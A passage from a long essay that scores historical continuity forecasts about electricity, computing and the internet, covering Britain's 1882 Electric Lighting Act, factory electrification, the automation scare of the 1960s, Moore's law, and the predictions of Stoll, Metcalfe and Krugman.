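Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, accept that the Act did the industry some harm but argue that a financial crash in the same year did more. By the end of 1882, 39 British electrical ventures had raised £2.2 million in cash. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which sold an American arc-light system, and to the local firms that had bought rights to it. Together they raised £1.2 million, compared with about £370,000 for Edison before 1886. In August, Brush's directors paid out the licence money as a 100 percent dividend, and in December they told shareholders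 to send more cash because the company had undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the local firms had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their money. For years afterwards investors wouldn't fund electrical companies, and customers demanded long warranties before they paid.

Kennedy and Delargy also show that determined people could get round the Act. The towns' powers came from their control of the streets, so a private company in Liverpool strung its cables over the roofs. Small companies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton also supplied the public without official permission. The buyouts that investors had feared were rather generous. Of 17 companies that towns bought before 1914, only one sold under compulsion, and the average return was 11.1 percent a year. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the fears of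 the early 1880s were "badly misguided".

The last point is weaker than it looks. Only four of the 17 companies, those in Liverpool, Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton, certainly started before Parliament softened the terms in 1888, and all four started without using the Act. The 17 companies' returns therefore don't show how an investor would have done under the original terms, which hardly anyone accepted. The crash is probably the better explanation for the sudden lack of money at the end of 1882, and the Act for much of the wait until 1888, since many of the companies that raised money then had been waiting for the terms to be softened. Gas was also much cheaper in Britain than in the United States, which would have slowed electric lighting under any law.

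The comparison with gas had a second flaw, which took longer to show. Companies made gas in the town where they sold it, so it made sense to put the local council in charge. Electricity is cheaper to generate in large stations that serve whole regions, and Thomson had told the 1879 committee that it could travel 300 miles. Parliament gave the towns control anyway. It did not set up a Central Electricity Board until 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Lawmakers in 1882 correctly expected electricity supply to tend towards monopoly, as gas had, but they thought each monopoly would cover a single town.

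### Did electric light destroy gas?

Many investors made the opposite mistake and expected electricity to displace gas too soon. Gas shareholders sold their shares on rumours of electric lighting. In June 1882 The Spectator was already discussing the possibility that electric light would make gas unprofitable to sell. Yet between 1890 and 1914 the number of gas customers in Britain tripled and gas sales doubled.

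Gas companies managed this partly by improving the old product. The improved Welsbach mantle, introduced in 1892, gave a better light, and coin-in-the-slot meters let the companies sell to households that they wouldn't have trusted with credit. The more perceptive gas engineers also looked for other uses for gas and found them in cooking and heating. William Siemens called electric light a "light of luxury", and its customers in the 1880s were mostly theatres, hotels, ocean liners and rich people's houses. Electric light did eventually replace gas light, so the forecast was right about lamps. But anyone who had sold gas shares because of it in 1882 would have been decades early, as were the people who forecast the picture telephone.

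### From line shafts to motors

Electricians in 1880 took gas as their yardstick. A lecturer in *Chemical news and Journal of physical science* asked whether the new light could be "divided, distributed, and measured" as gas was. Factory owners similarly saw the electric motor as a replacement for the steam engine, and it took them about forty years to get the full benefit of it. They got there in steps:

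1. A steam engine turned long shafts under the factory ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use, and machines had to stand where the belts could reach them.
2. An electric motor took the steam engine's place and turned the same shafts.
3. Under "group drive", several motors each turned a shorter shaft, which served a group of related machines.
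4. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, and power reached it through a wire.

Replacing the engine saved some fuel but left the factory as it was. Unit drive let the owner remove the shafts. Walls then no longer had to hold up heavy overhead machinery, so a factory could be a light, single-storey structure. Engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which let materials move through faster and with less carrying back and forth. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

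In Japanese spinning mills, little of the gain came from the motors themselves. A study using 1938 data found that unit drive cut power consumption by only 7 to 8 percent compared with group drive, although output per spindle also rose. An earlier study, from 1923, found that unit drive cost 10 to 27 percent more to install. That was a poor bargain for an owner keeping an old mill, but the calculation left out the possible savings from putting up a cheaper building designed for unit drive. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports both findings. Paul David, an economic historian, had made the slow electrification of factories famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which argued that computers would also take a long time to raise productivity.

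The delay in the United States was long. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American factories in 1919, 37 years after Edison opened his New York station, and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't account for, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth in labour productivity rose from a trend of 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 percent in the 1920s. A forecast that extended the pre-war trend would have missed this acceleration.

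Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. In 15 of 17 groups, factories needed less capital for each unit of output by the end of the 1920s, reversing the earlier trend. Industries that had electrified more tended to save more capital. One would expect this if firms were getting rid of shafts and heavy buildings and keeping their machines busier.

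David and Wright give two reasons for the delay. First, owners with a serviceable steam-powered factory had little to gain by scrapping it, so unit drive did not spread until there was a boom in new construction. Second, cheap power from large regional utilities arrived only after about 1914 to 1917, helped by political changes that largely freed American utilities from regulation by town governments. The lag is therefore roughly forty years if measured from the first central station, but only a few years if measured from the arrival of cheap power.

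The surge also had causes other than electricity. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another, which is plausible but makes it hard to say how much of the 5 percent came from electric motors.

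### Did other countries wait as long?

In Britain, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1873 and 1913 and by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of industries, as it did in nearly all the American ones. British factories started late but then electrified faster than American ones had, and by the end of the 1930s they had essentially caught up. David and Wright explain this by arguing that a follower can copy a finished method without repeating the leader's mistakes. The British record supports their account of how the gains came about, but it counts against treating forty years as a standard waiting time. It also suggests that electricity alone did not produce productivity growth of 5 percent a year, since British factories ended up about as electrified as American ones with a much smaller rise in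 productivity growth.

Japan switched even faster. By 1930 its factories had moved to electric power more completely than those in the United States, though Japan had borrowed all the technology. In 1910, weaving factories with electric motors were already more profitable than those with steam or petroleum engines. Many small weaving workshops had never had a steam engine, so they went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. They had no old system of shafts to write off, so they largely avoided the long delay.

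The national figures for Japan are less clear. In the estimates David and Wright prefer, productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing rose from 2.2 percent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent. But in an older set, growth was slower in the 1920s than in the years on either side. Since Ristuccia and Solomou found no general boost either, the American surge may be a poor guide to how electrification usually affected national productivity.

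Local evidence also suggests that some effects came early. Leknes and Modalsli (2020), in *Who Benefited from Industrialization?*, found that Norwegian municipalities that got hydropower plants between 1891 and 1920 shifted towards industry faster than others, and that people there moved between occupations more. This evidence is about jobs, though, and a place can gain factories long before anyone works out how best to lay them out.

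### Could anyone steal electricity?

Section 23 of the Electric Lighting Act also made anyone who fraudulently used electricity guilty of larceny, the existing crime of theft. English judges had held in 1853 that a person could steal gas by piping it round the meter. Electricity was a harder case because it was not obvious that it was a thing, and Parliament avoided that question by declaring its fraudulent use to be larceny.

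Germany's penal code of 1871 defined theft as taking a movable thing that belonged to someone else. In 1896, and again in 1899, the Reichsgericht, the country's highest court, held that electric current was not a thing in this sense because it had no physical body. Tapping someone's cable resembled theft, but German courts could not punish an act merely because it resembled a crime. In April 1900 the legislature passed a short statute that made taking electrical energy a separate offence.

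In the Dutch case, a dentist in The Hague had stopped his electricity meter with a knitting needle and kept using current. Dutch law punished the taking of a "good" that belonged to another, and the defence argued that electricity was not a good. In May 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the conviction. The judges reasoned that people could produce electricity, store it and transfer it to others, and that it had value because making it took money and effort and its owner could sell it. The law on theft was meant to protect what people owned, including electricity.

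The same-problem claim has two parts, that the wrong is an old one and that existing rules will cover it. All three countries eventually treated the wrong as an old one in law. Existing rules covered it in the Netherlands but not in Germany, partly because the Dutch law's "good" is broader than the German law's "thing", and partly because the judges read the wording differently. The German judges considered what electricity physically was, while the Dutch judges considered what people did with it. The Dutch court also ruled a quarter of a century later, when paying for current by the meter had become ordinary.

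A new statute can also be narrower than an old concept. The German law of 1900 covered only energy taken through a conductor not meant for the normal supply. The dentist used his own wiring and tampered only with the meter, so that law probably would not have applied to what he did, although he might have been convicted of fraud.

### Scoring the forecasts

Few of these people gave a date, and none gave a probability, so the scores below are rough. Some of the forecasts are implicit in what people did. For example, factory owners who connected an electric motor to their old drive shafts acted as if the motor would do the steam engine's job and little else.

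Friedrich Engels forecast a sweeping break after reading about Deprez's experiments in long-distance power transmission. In an 1883 letter to the German socialist Eduard Bernstein, he wrote that the discovery would free industry from almost all local limits and would eventually do more than anything else to abolish the opposition between town and country. The technical half of the forecast was good, since transmission did let factories use distant waterfalls, even though Deprez was delivering only 32 percent of the energy to the far end at the time. The social half failed, or at least has not come true yet. This fits Wise's finding that forecasts of a technology's effects do worse than forecasts of the technology itself.

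| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can subdivide the light (Preece, 1879) | Same-trend | Wrong within a year |
| Electricity supply will tend towards monopoly, as gas did (Parliament, 1882) | Same-problem | Right, but on a much larger scale |
| Purchase terms like those for tramways will do (Parliament, 1882) | Same-problem | Wrong; amended after six years |
| The law of theft already covers current | Same-problem | Wrong in Germany, right in the Netherlands |
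| Electricity will mainly do the work of gas light | Same-use | Right in the 1880s, then far too narrow |
| A motor will mainly do the work of a steam engine | Same-use | Fair until about 1920, then far too narrow |
| Factory productivity will keep to its pre-war path | Same-trend | Wrong in the United States in the 1920s |
| Power can travel 300 miles by wire (Thomson, 1879) | Break | Right |
| Electric light will soon ruin the gas companies (investors, around 1882) | Break | Wrong |
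| Electric power will end the opposition of town and country (Engels, 1883) | Break | Wrong so far |

The table has no same-pace claim because nobody in these disputes made a clear one. A prediction in 1882 that electric power would take decades to transform factories, as steam had, would have been right about the United States but too pessimistic about Japan's small weaving workshops, where electric motors were already the more profitable choice by 1910.

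## How did continuity forecasts fare for computing?

Until the 1940s, "computer" was usually a job title. People with pencils and desk calculators worked out tables and solved equations for scientists, engineers and armies. The first estimates of how many electronic machines a country needed were based on this work alone. This was much the same mistake as replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts.

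### A handful of machines

LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* quotes another version, dated 1950, of Hartree's view that Britain's first three computers would be enough. The three were at Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory, and Hartree allowed for a fourth in Scotland, "but that's about all".

In 1946, according to Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree*, Hartree said that the effects of the computer Alan Turing was designing at the laboratory were too vast to conceive, because it would make one field of human activity 1,000 times faster. He also knew that offices were interested in computers. According to a company diary quoted in *Early British Computers*, he heard in May 1947 that two men from J. Lyons, a British catering company, were asking about electronic calculators for office work. He wrote to invite them to a meeting, three years before he thought Britain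 needed three or four computers. Lyons went on to build LEO, a commercial version of the Cambridge machine and the first computer to do regular business work.

Howard Aiken may never have made the forecast that people laugh at, that a few computers would meet all of the United States' needs. Today in Science History lists a popular version in which six would be enough, but the 1947 date comes from a book that gave no source. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but he was talking about a special kind of use, not everything the country might want to compute.

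Aiken did make a different claim in 1956, when he said it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever met if a machine for solving differential equations and a machine for making out department-store bills turned out to share the same basic logic (quoted by Samuel in *Great Quote on Early Computing*). Taken at face value, this is a same-use claim about design, and it was already out of date. A reader commenting on Cook's *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (2021) points out that LEO had been doing similar office work for years by then, and doubts that Aiken could have been unaware of business computers. Aiken may have meant something narrower.

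### Dividing the work by the speed

These forecasters left no workings that anyone quotes, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

machines needed = people now calculating ÷ people whose work one machine can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 people in a country calculate for a living and that one machine does the work of 1,000 of them. The country then needs four machines to do all their work.

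The division is correct, but the 4,000 is wrong because it leaves out the clerks who calculate wages, bills and stock. If there were 400,000 of them, the answer would rise to 404 machines. Lyons's staff recognized in 1947 that this clerical work was calculation, and anyone who walked through a large office could have seen the same.

The other error is that the amount of calculation doesn't stay fixed when its price falls. A rough way to allow for this is

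machines needed = 404 × (fall in cost)^e

where e measures how strongly demand responds to price. The simple division assumes that e is 0. If calculation becomes 100 times cheaper and e is 0.5, the country needs about 4,000 machines, and if e is 1 it needs about 40,000. Even this is too low, because it only scales up work that people were already paying for. Nobody in 1950 was buying a small quantity of email at a high price.

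Hartree compared the new speed of computing to travelling from London to Cambridge in five seconds. If the trip were that fast, many more people would make it, because they could live in one city and have lunch in the other. A railway planner who based a forecast on the number of passengers in 1946 would miss this new demand and conclude that one carriage could serve the whole route. Forecasts that a few computers would be enough similarly missed the demand that faster computing would create.

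In fairness to Darwin, the machines of 1950 were expensive and unreliable, and few people could program them. Others also thought of computing as a shared national service. The British government set up a mathematics division at the National Physical Laboratory in 1945 to coordinate machine computation, and *Early British Computers* calls the division's planned machine the "British national computer".

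### Moore's ten years

The best-known continuity forecast in computing predicted enormous change, and it succeeded. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected that by 1975 it might be cheapest to put 65,000 components on one silicon chip. Gordon Moore was then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and about 60 components would fit on a chip in the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

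The quantity he forecast was a particular one. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making and packaging it, but beyond some point too many of the chips come out faulty. In between there is a number of components at which each one costs least. According to Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five values of this number, for the years from 1959 to 1964, and extended it. It had been doubling every year, and ten more doublings from 64 give

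64 × 2^10 = 65,536

Moore was more confident about the next few years than about the whole decade. In a passage reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, he called the longer-term rate of increase "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) checked his ten-year forecast, using a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits as the data point for 1975. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in complexity. He attributed part of this increase to larger chips and much of the rest to tighter packing of components, as line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5. He revised the forecast, expecting the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

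Over forty years, Moore's correction from doubling every year to doubling every two years reduces the predicted growth from a factor of 2^40 to 2^20, which is about a million times less. Extending the 1965 line to 2015 would have given a figure far too high. The revised rate held for about four decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 9.6 billion by 2015, and the largest processors on sale that year had about 10 billion. Some related trends ended sooner. The rapid rise in processor clock speeds, which Moore had not forecast, ended in the mid-2000s.

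Moore's forecast succeeded partly because the industry worked to meet it. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around the expected rate, and a firm that fell behind would lose to one that kept pace. The forecast is therefore a poor model for trends that nobody is trying to sustain.

Moore also predicted the uses of cheap chips well. He thought they would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and portable personal communications equipment. Wise found that forecasts of uses usually fare badly, but Moore started from what a component would cost and asked what people would build at that price, whereas Hartree and Darwin had started from the existing work. Extending the trend meant expecting computers to do new kinds of work.

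### The automation scare

In March 1964 a group of academics, activists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and the publisher of Scientific American. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

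The committee cited figures to support this. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, faster than the historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and about 30 percent of Black teenagers in the labour force were out of work. Officially, four million people were unemployed, but the committee thought more than eight million wanted jobs, since many had given up looking. It credited private industry with creating only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". It expected no significant job creation in the private sector in the coming years if computers spread through the service industries, as many experts predicted. It proposed that every family have a right to an adequate income, whether or not anyone in the family worked.

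One signer, the writer Michael Harrington, reported in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that ten men could make as many car engine blocks as 400 had made ten years before, and that 14 operators tended the machines that blew 90 percent of the country's glass bulbs. But such plants were still exceptional. A rebuttal in The New York Review of Books quoted the journalist Charles Silberman, who had found in 1965 that, ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process.

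Five months after the memorandum, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and IBM's Thomas Watson Jr., who took no part in recommendations involving computers. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that technical progress had sped up, but it found no "sharp break" and thought one unlikely in the next decade.

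The Commission looked at much the same productivity figures over a longer period. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Excluding farming, the post-war figure was 2.5 percent. This was faster than before but far from a glut. The committee's high figures covered only three years of recovery from a recession, when output per hour tends to rise quickly.

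The Commission also had a study of 20 major innovations, which found that the time from a technical discovery to recognition of its commercial value had fallen from about 30 years, for innovations before the First World War, to 9 years for those after the Second. Even so, a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have a large effect on the economy. The Commission reasoned that anything that would matter much by 1976 must already be in commercial development.

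On jobs, its argument was arithmetic. Unemployment stays level only if

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − fall in average hours

The Commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year over the coming decade and the labour force by 1.9 percent, while hours fell by perhaps 0.4 percent. Output would have to grow by a little over 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. If demand grew that fast, in its view, displaced workers would find other jobs, because "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment had just fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent after the tax cuts of 1964. It had fallen most among people with the least schooling, which is hard to explain if machines had made them unemployable.

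This was a same-problem claim, because the Commission thought unemployment had its usual cause, too little spending, and that the government already had the tools to deal with it. But its reassuring forecast about jobs depended on the economy growing faster than 3.5 percent a year for a sustained period, which by the Commission's own account had seldom, if ever, happened.

### What happened to employment

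The memorandum's forecast failed quickly. American unemployment was below 4 percent in every year from 1966 to 1969, though spending on the Vietnam War helped. By the Commission's figures, private employment outside farming rose from about 48.6 million in 1964 to about 62 million in 1975, a recession year. The committee's point about people who gave up looking for work was also wrong for the country as a whole, since the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 59 percent to 61 percent over the same period as women took paid jobs.

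The Commission did better, though partly by luck. It published a government projection that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, assuming 3 percent unemployment. The actual number was about 85.8 million, only 3 percent lower. Unemployment was 8.5 percent that year, but the total was still close because the labour force had grown to nearly 94 million, more than the projection implied. Spending policy also proved to be an unreliable tool. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, so a government that used its budget to fight one made the other worse.

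The economist Wassily Leontief had noted this weakness in December 1966, when he reviewed the Commission's work in The New York Review of Books. He asked how a planned deficit could create jobs if higher wages and prices absorbed it, and wrote that the economists of the day had no answer.

Leontief's other objection compared workers to horses. The United States had some 20 million horses in 1910, and the number had been rising for as long as anyone had counted. A forecast made in 1907 from past trends would have projected continued growth in both horse employment and oats per horse. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced horses, and no amount of deficit spending could have kept them in work. Leontief thought people could escape the same fate because they vote and some of them own property, so the real issue was how to divide income between workers and owners.

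The comparison with horses has not come true for computers as a forecast of mass unemployment, although for a while it seemed to be coming true. Unemployment had been climbing from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 percent in 1982, but as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes, the long rise ended there. The comparison still seems right as a criticism of the Commission's method, because no horse census taken up to 1907 showed any sign of the decline that followed.

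### Herbert Simon on both sides

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon forecast both continuity and rapid change at the same time. In 1957 he and Allen Newell announced that the world now had machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" these would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much change these very well-informed men expected within about ten years. They predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later. In a 1965 book, as quoted by AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but in 1985 they were still far from able to do so.

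Simon thought the automation scare was nonsense. In a May 1966 letter, he argued that unemployment was under 4 percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical advance, so economic institutions, not technology, must determine how many people have jobs. He forecast that average incomes would reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Heilbroner had worried that people would run out of things to buy, and Simon replied that with a little warning they would think of something.

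Simon was right about employment and about people's ability to spend money, but the incomes he projected were far too high. According to Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, $28,000 in 1966 is more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, and nobody at the time foresaw that middle-class incomes would stagnate. Doubling in twenty years requires growth of 3.5 percent a year. Simon's income forecast failed because it assumed the post-war boom would continue, and growth slowed.

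Simon could believe in both capable machines and plentiful jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when workers do the tasks at which they are relatively best. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 invoices or clean two rooms, while a person can write one invoice or clean one room. The machine is better at both tasks, but it could write 50 invoices in the time it takes to clean a room, while the person could write only one. As long as machine time is scarce, the person should therefore do the cleaning. In a 1960 essay on work in 1985, Simon expected people to keep the jobs that need flexible thinking, nimble hands and eyes, and legs that can cope with rough ground. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks this essay holds up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about artificial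 intelligence.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not what they will earn. If a machine can clean in one hour the rooms that take a cleaner two, and an hour of machine time costs less than two hours of the cleaner's wages, the employer will buy the machine unless the cleaner accepts less. Horses could still do useful work in 1960, but often not enough to cover the cost of their feed. Employment held up while computers could do only some of the work. Simon's optimism about jobs was never tested against machines that could do the rest, because his forecast of what machines could do had failed.

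### Who lost

Even in the good years, there was more movement in the labor market than the totals showed. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million, and the Commission wrote that too many of those who left had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years. Tractors and other machinery caused most of this, and computers had little to do with it.

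The Commission pictured the labour market as a queue. Employers start at the front, with the applicants they find most attractive, and stop when they have enough workers. More spending moves the stopping point further back, but it doesn't change who stands at the end. In 1964 the people at the end were mostly those with little schooling, older workers and Black workers, whom many employers also refused to hire because of their race.

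Akst reports that the share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, although early retirement accounts for some of this. Median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for those who had not finished high school. Manufacturing lost 6.3 million jobs between January 1990 and January 2010, more than a third of the total. Technology, imports and the 2008 recession all contributed, and nobody has a clean way to separate their effects. The memorandum's picture of men who drop out of the labour force and never return was fairly accurate for a large group of men, but wrong for the country as a whole.

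Daniel Bell probably came closest to being right. In 1956, ten years before he signed the Commission's report, he dismissed the idea of unattended factories and a jobless population as silly. He also expected that many older workers would never again find suitable jobs. He predicted that "small geographical pockets" would become depressed as old industries closed or moved, but the pockets turned out to be large.

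### How long each claim held

The same-use claim held for the shortest time. It described British computers fairly well until LEO began regular office work in 1951, and it was wrong by the time Aiken made his remark in 1956.

Forecasts that existing trends would continue were right for some trends and wrong for others. The number of components on a chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1975 and then about every two years until at least the mid-2010s. Growth in productivity and family income stayed on its post-war path only until about 1973. The slowdown that followed came during a computer boom and puzzled economists for years.

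The claim that unemployment would be the same problem with computers as before held up in the sense that computers did not cause the mass joblessness predicted in "The Triple Revolution", either then or in the following half-century. The claim that governments could always cure unemployment by spending held up for less than ten years. Neither outcome settles whether old laws and moral rules could cope with computers.

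The forecast that computing would spread at the same pace as earlier technologies was more accurate than predictions that computers would take over most work by the 1970s or 1980s. How closely computing matched the earlier technologies depends on the starting date. About half of American households owned a computer in 2000, 49 years after the first business computer but only 23 years after the first mass-market home computers went on sale.

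## How did continuity forecasts fare for the internet?

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main long-distance lines in the United States, and traffic on them roughly doubled every year. Then the web brought in the general public. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that American traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, then returned to doubling yearly in 1997. The most famous forecasts about the internet date from this burst or the few years after it. Some forecasters doubted that the burst would lead to much, and others assumed that it would continue.

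### Stoll and the shopping mall

The astronomer Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when he wrote "The Internet? Bah!" for the Newsweek issue of February 27, 1995. Stoll thought no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and no network would change how government works. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) calls the column one of the most off-target commentaries ever published about the early web.

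He also doubted that people would shop online, and asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month. His reasons were that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Hasnain reproduces the passage in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*.

The problem with online payment was temporary. By the end of 1997, 10 million people in the United States and Canada had bought something on the web, and AP reported that Americans were getting comfortable with paying by credit card. The lack of salespeople was permanent, but many customers did not miss them.

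The column is easier to score than most because Stoll named some rival forecasts. Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, predicted that people would soon buy books and newspapers directly over the internet. Stoll replied "Uh, sure," according to the copy of the column in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, although electronic books didn't sell widely until the late 2000s. Negroponte clearly did better. But Stoll also mocked the promise that stores would become obsolete, and about five-sixths of American retail sales still happen offline. His forecast about teachers has held up fairly well too.

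Stoll was wrong to say "never", but he would have been right to predict that shops would still sell far more than websites in 2005. In a 2010 comment on the website Boing Boing, he called the column a howler and said he had been arguing against people who thought the internet would solve society's problems.

### Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, made a very different sceptical forecast in the trade magazine InfoWorld on December 4, 1995. He noted that almost everyone else's predictions for 1996 depended on the internet continuing to grow exponentially. He predicted that it would instead "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's database of early predictions.

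This was a discontinuity forecast, since Metcalfe expected a steep trend to end in failure. He argued that the internet was already overloaded at times and that its basic protocols handled overload badly. Customers also paid a flat rate, so extra traffic brought in no money for extra capacity. He repeated the forecast in March 1996, citing a market research prediction of a "hangover" for the internet that year.

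The internet did not collapse, and Metcalfe put a copy of his column through a blender and swallowed it in front of an audience. In a later message to network engineers, he admitted that he had been wrong about 1996 but said that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his story. The network engineer Scott Bradner gave a better explanation than luck in *Was Bob a year too early?* (Bradner, 1997). He pointed out that the internet is a collection of separately run networks, so one or more of them can have serious trouble without bringing down the whole.

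Metcalfe was right about the overload. Engineers who ran large networks later told Odlyzko that a shortage of capacity was one reason traffic growth slowed sharply in 1997. But Metcalfe's argument about money was badly wrong, because investors were about to pay for far more capacity than anyone needed.

### Krugman and the fax machine

In October 2026, the economist Noah Smith argued with fellow economist Paul Krugman about whether AI does anything for ordinary Americans. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) suggested that Krugman has a blind spot about new technologies, citing as evidence a forecast Krugman had made 28 years earlier.

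A short list of predictions beside the magazine column *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998) included the forecast that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically", and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". The first part predicted a trend break in the internet's growth, while the second was a continuity forecast about the economy.

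Krugman based his forecast on a flaw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb named after the same Robert Metcalfe. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other". If each person wants to contact only 20 others, the network has 10n useful connections, which only double when the membership doubles. This is a good objection to the law, but it doesn't explain why people would stop joining. A lot of what they did online was reading and shopping, which didn't depend on having something to say to other users.

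The column was about Kahn's 1967 list. Krugman counted only about a third of the 100 innovations as having arrived, and he took the outside view, concluding that people expect too much of technology. But like Albright a few years later, he found the successes mainly in information processing. They included home computers used to search databases and communicate. Krugman's count therefore gave reason for scepticism about the internet if it was classed with all technologies, but reason for optimism if it was classed with information technologies.

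The first part of the forecast failed. Traffic on the main American lines grew from 5,000–8,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1998 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002, so it was still doubling every year.

When Bitcoin enthusiasts used Krugman's old quote about the internet against him, he wrongly told Business Insider, in *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*, that it came from a playful New York Times piece written as if in 2098. In 2023 he accepted that it came from The Red Herring, though he still couldn't remember writing it. He conceded that he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but argued that the productivity figures supported the sceptics on the economic question and that information technology had given growth only a modest and short-lived lift. He asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine,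 which about one American household in five had around 1920 and almost all had or could use by 1970.

Comparing the internet with the washing machine is reasonable, but Krugman compared it with the fax machine, which is a much lower bar. The internet could easily have mattered less than the washing machine and still far more than the fax machine. Smith lists ways it helped companies, such as reorganising supply chains and finding customers, suppliers and workers more easily, and cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping. Smith grants that whether the total was disappointing depends on what one expected. Krugman never said how he would measure the fax machine's effect, so the second part of his forecast can't be scored exactly, but on any ordinary reading it looks wrong.

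### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998, two months before Krugman's column appeared, the U.S. Department of Commerce stated that traffic on the internet "has been doubling every 100 days". Newspapers reported this as a government finding. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, traced the department's figure to a software company's white paper, which credited the chief scientist of UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, but people who repeated the claim applied it to traffic on the whole internet.

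Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. Coffman and Odlyzko's measured rate of one doubling a year gives 8-fold growth over the same three years. A company that built for the first rate and got the second would then have almost 250 times the capacity it needed.

Anyone could have checked the claim with a calculator. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko checked an equally popular version, in which traffic doubled every three months. Starting from the known traffic at the end of 1994, that rate would have had each of 500 million users receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that received at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

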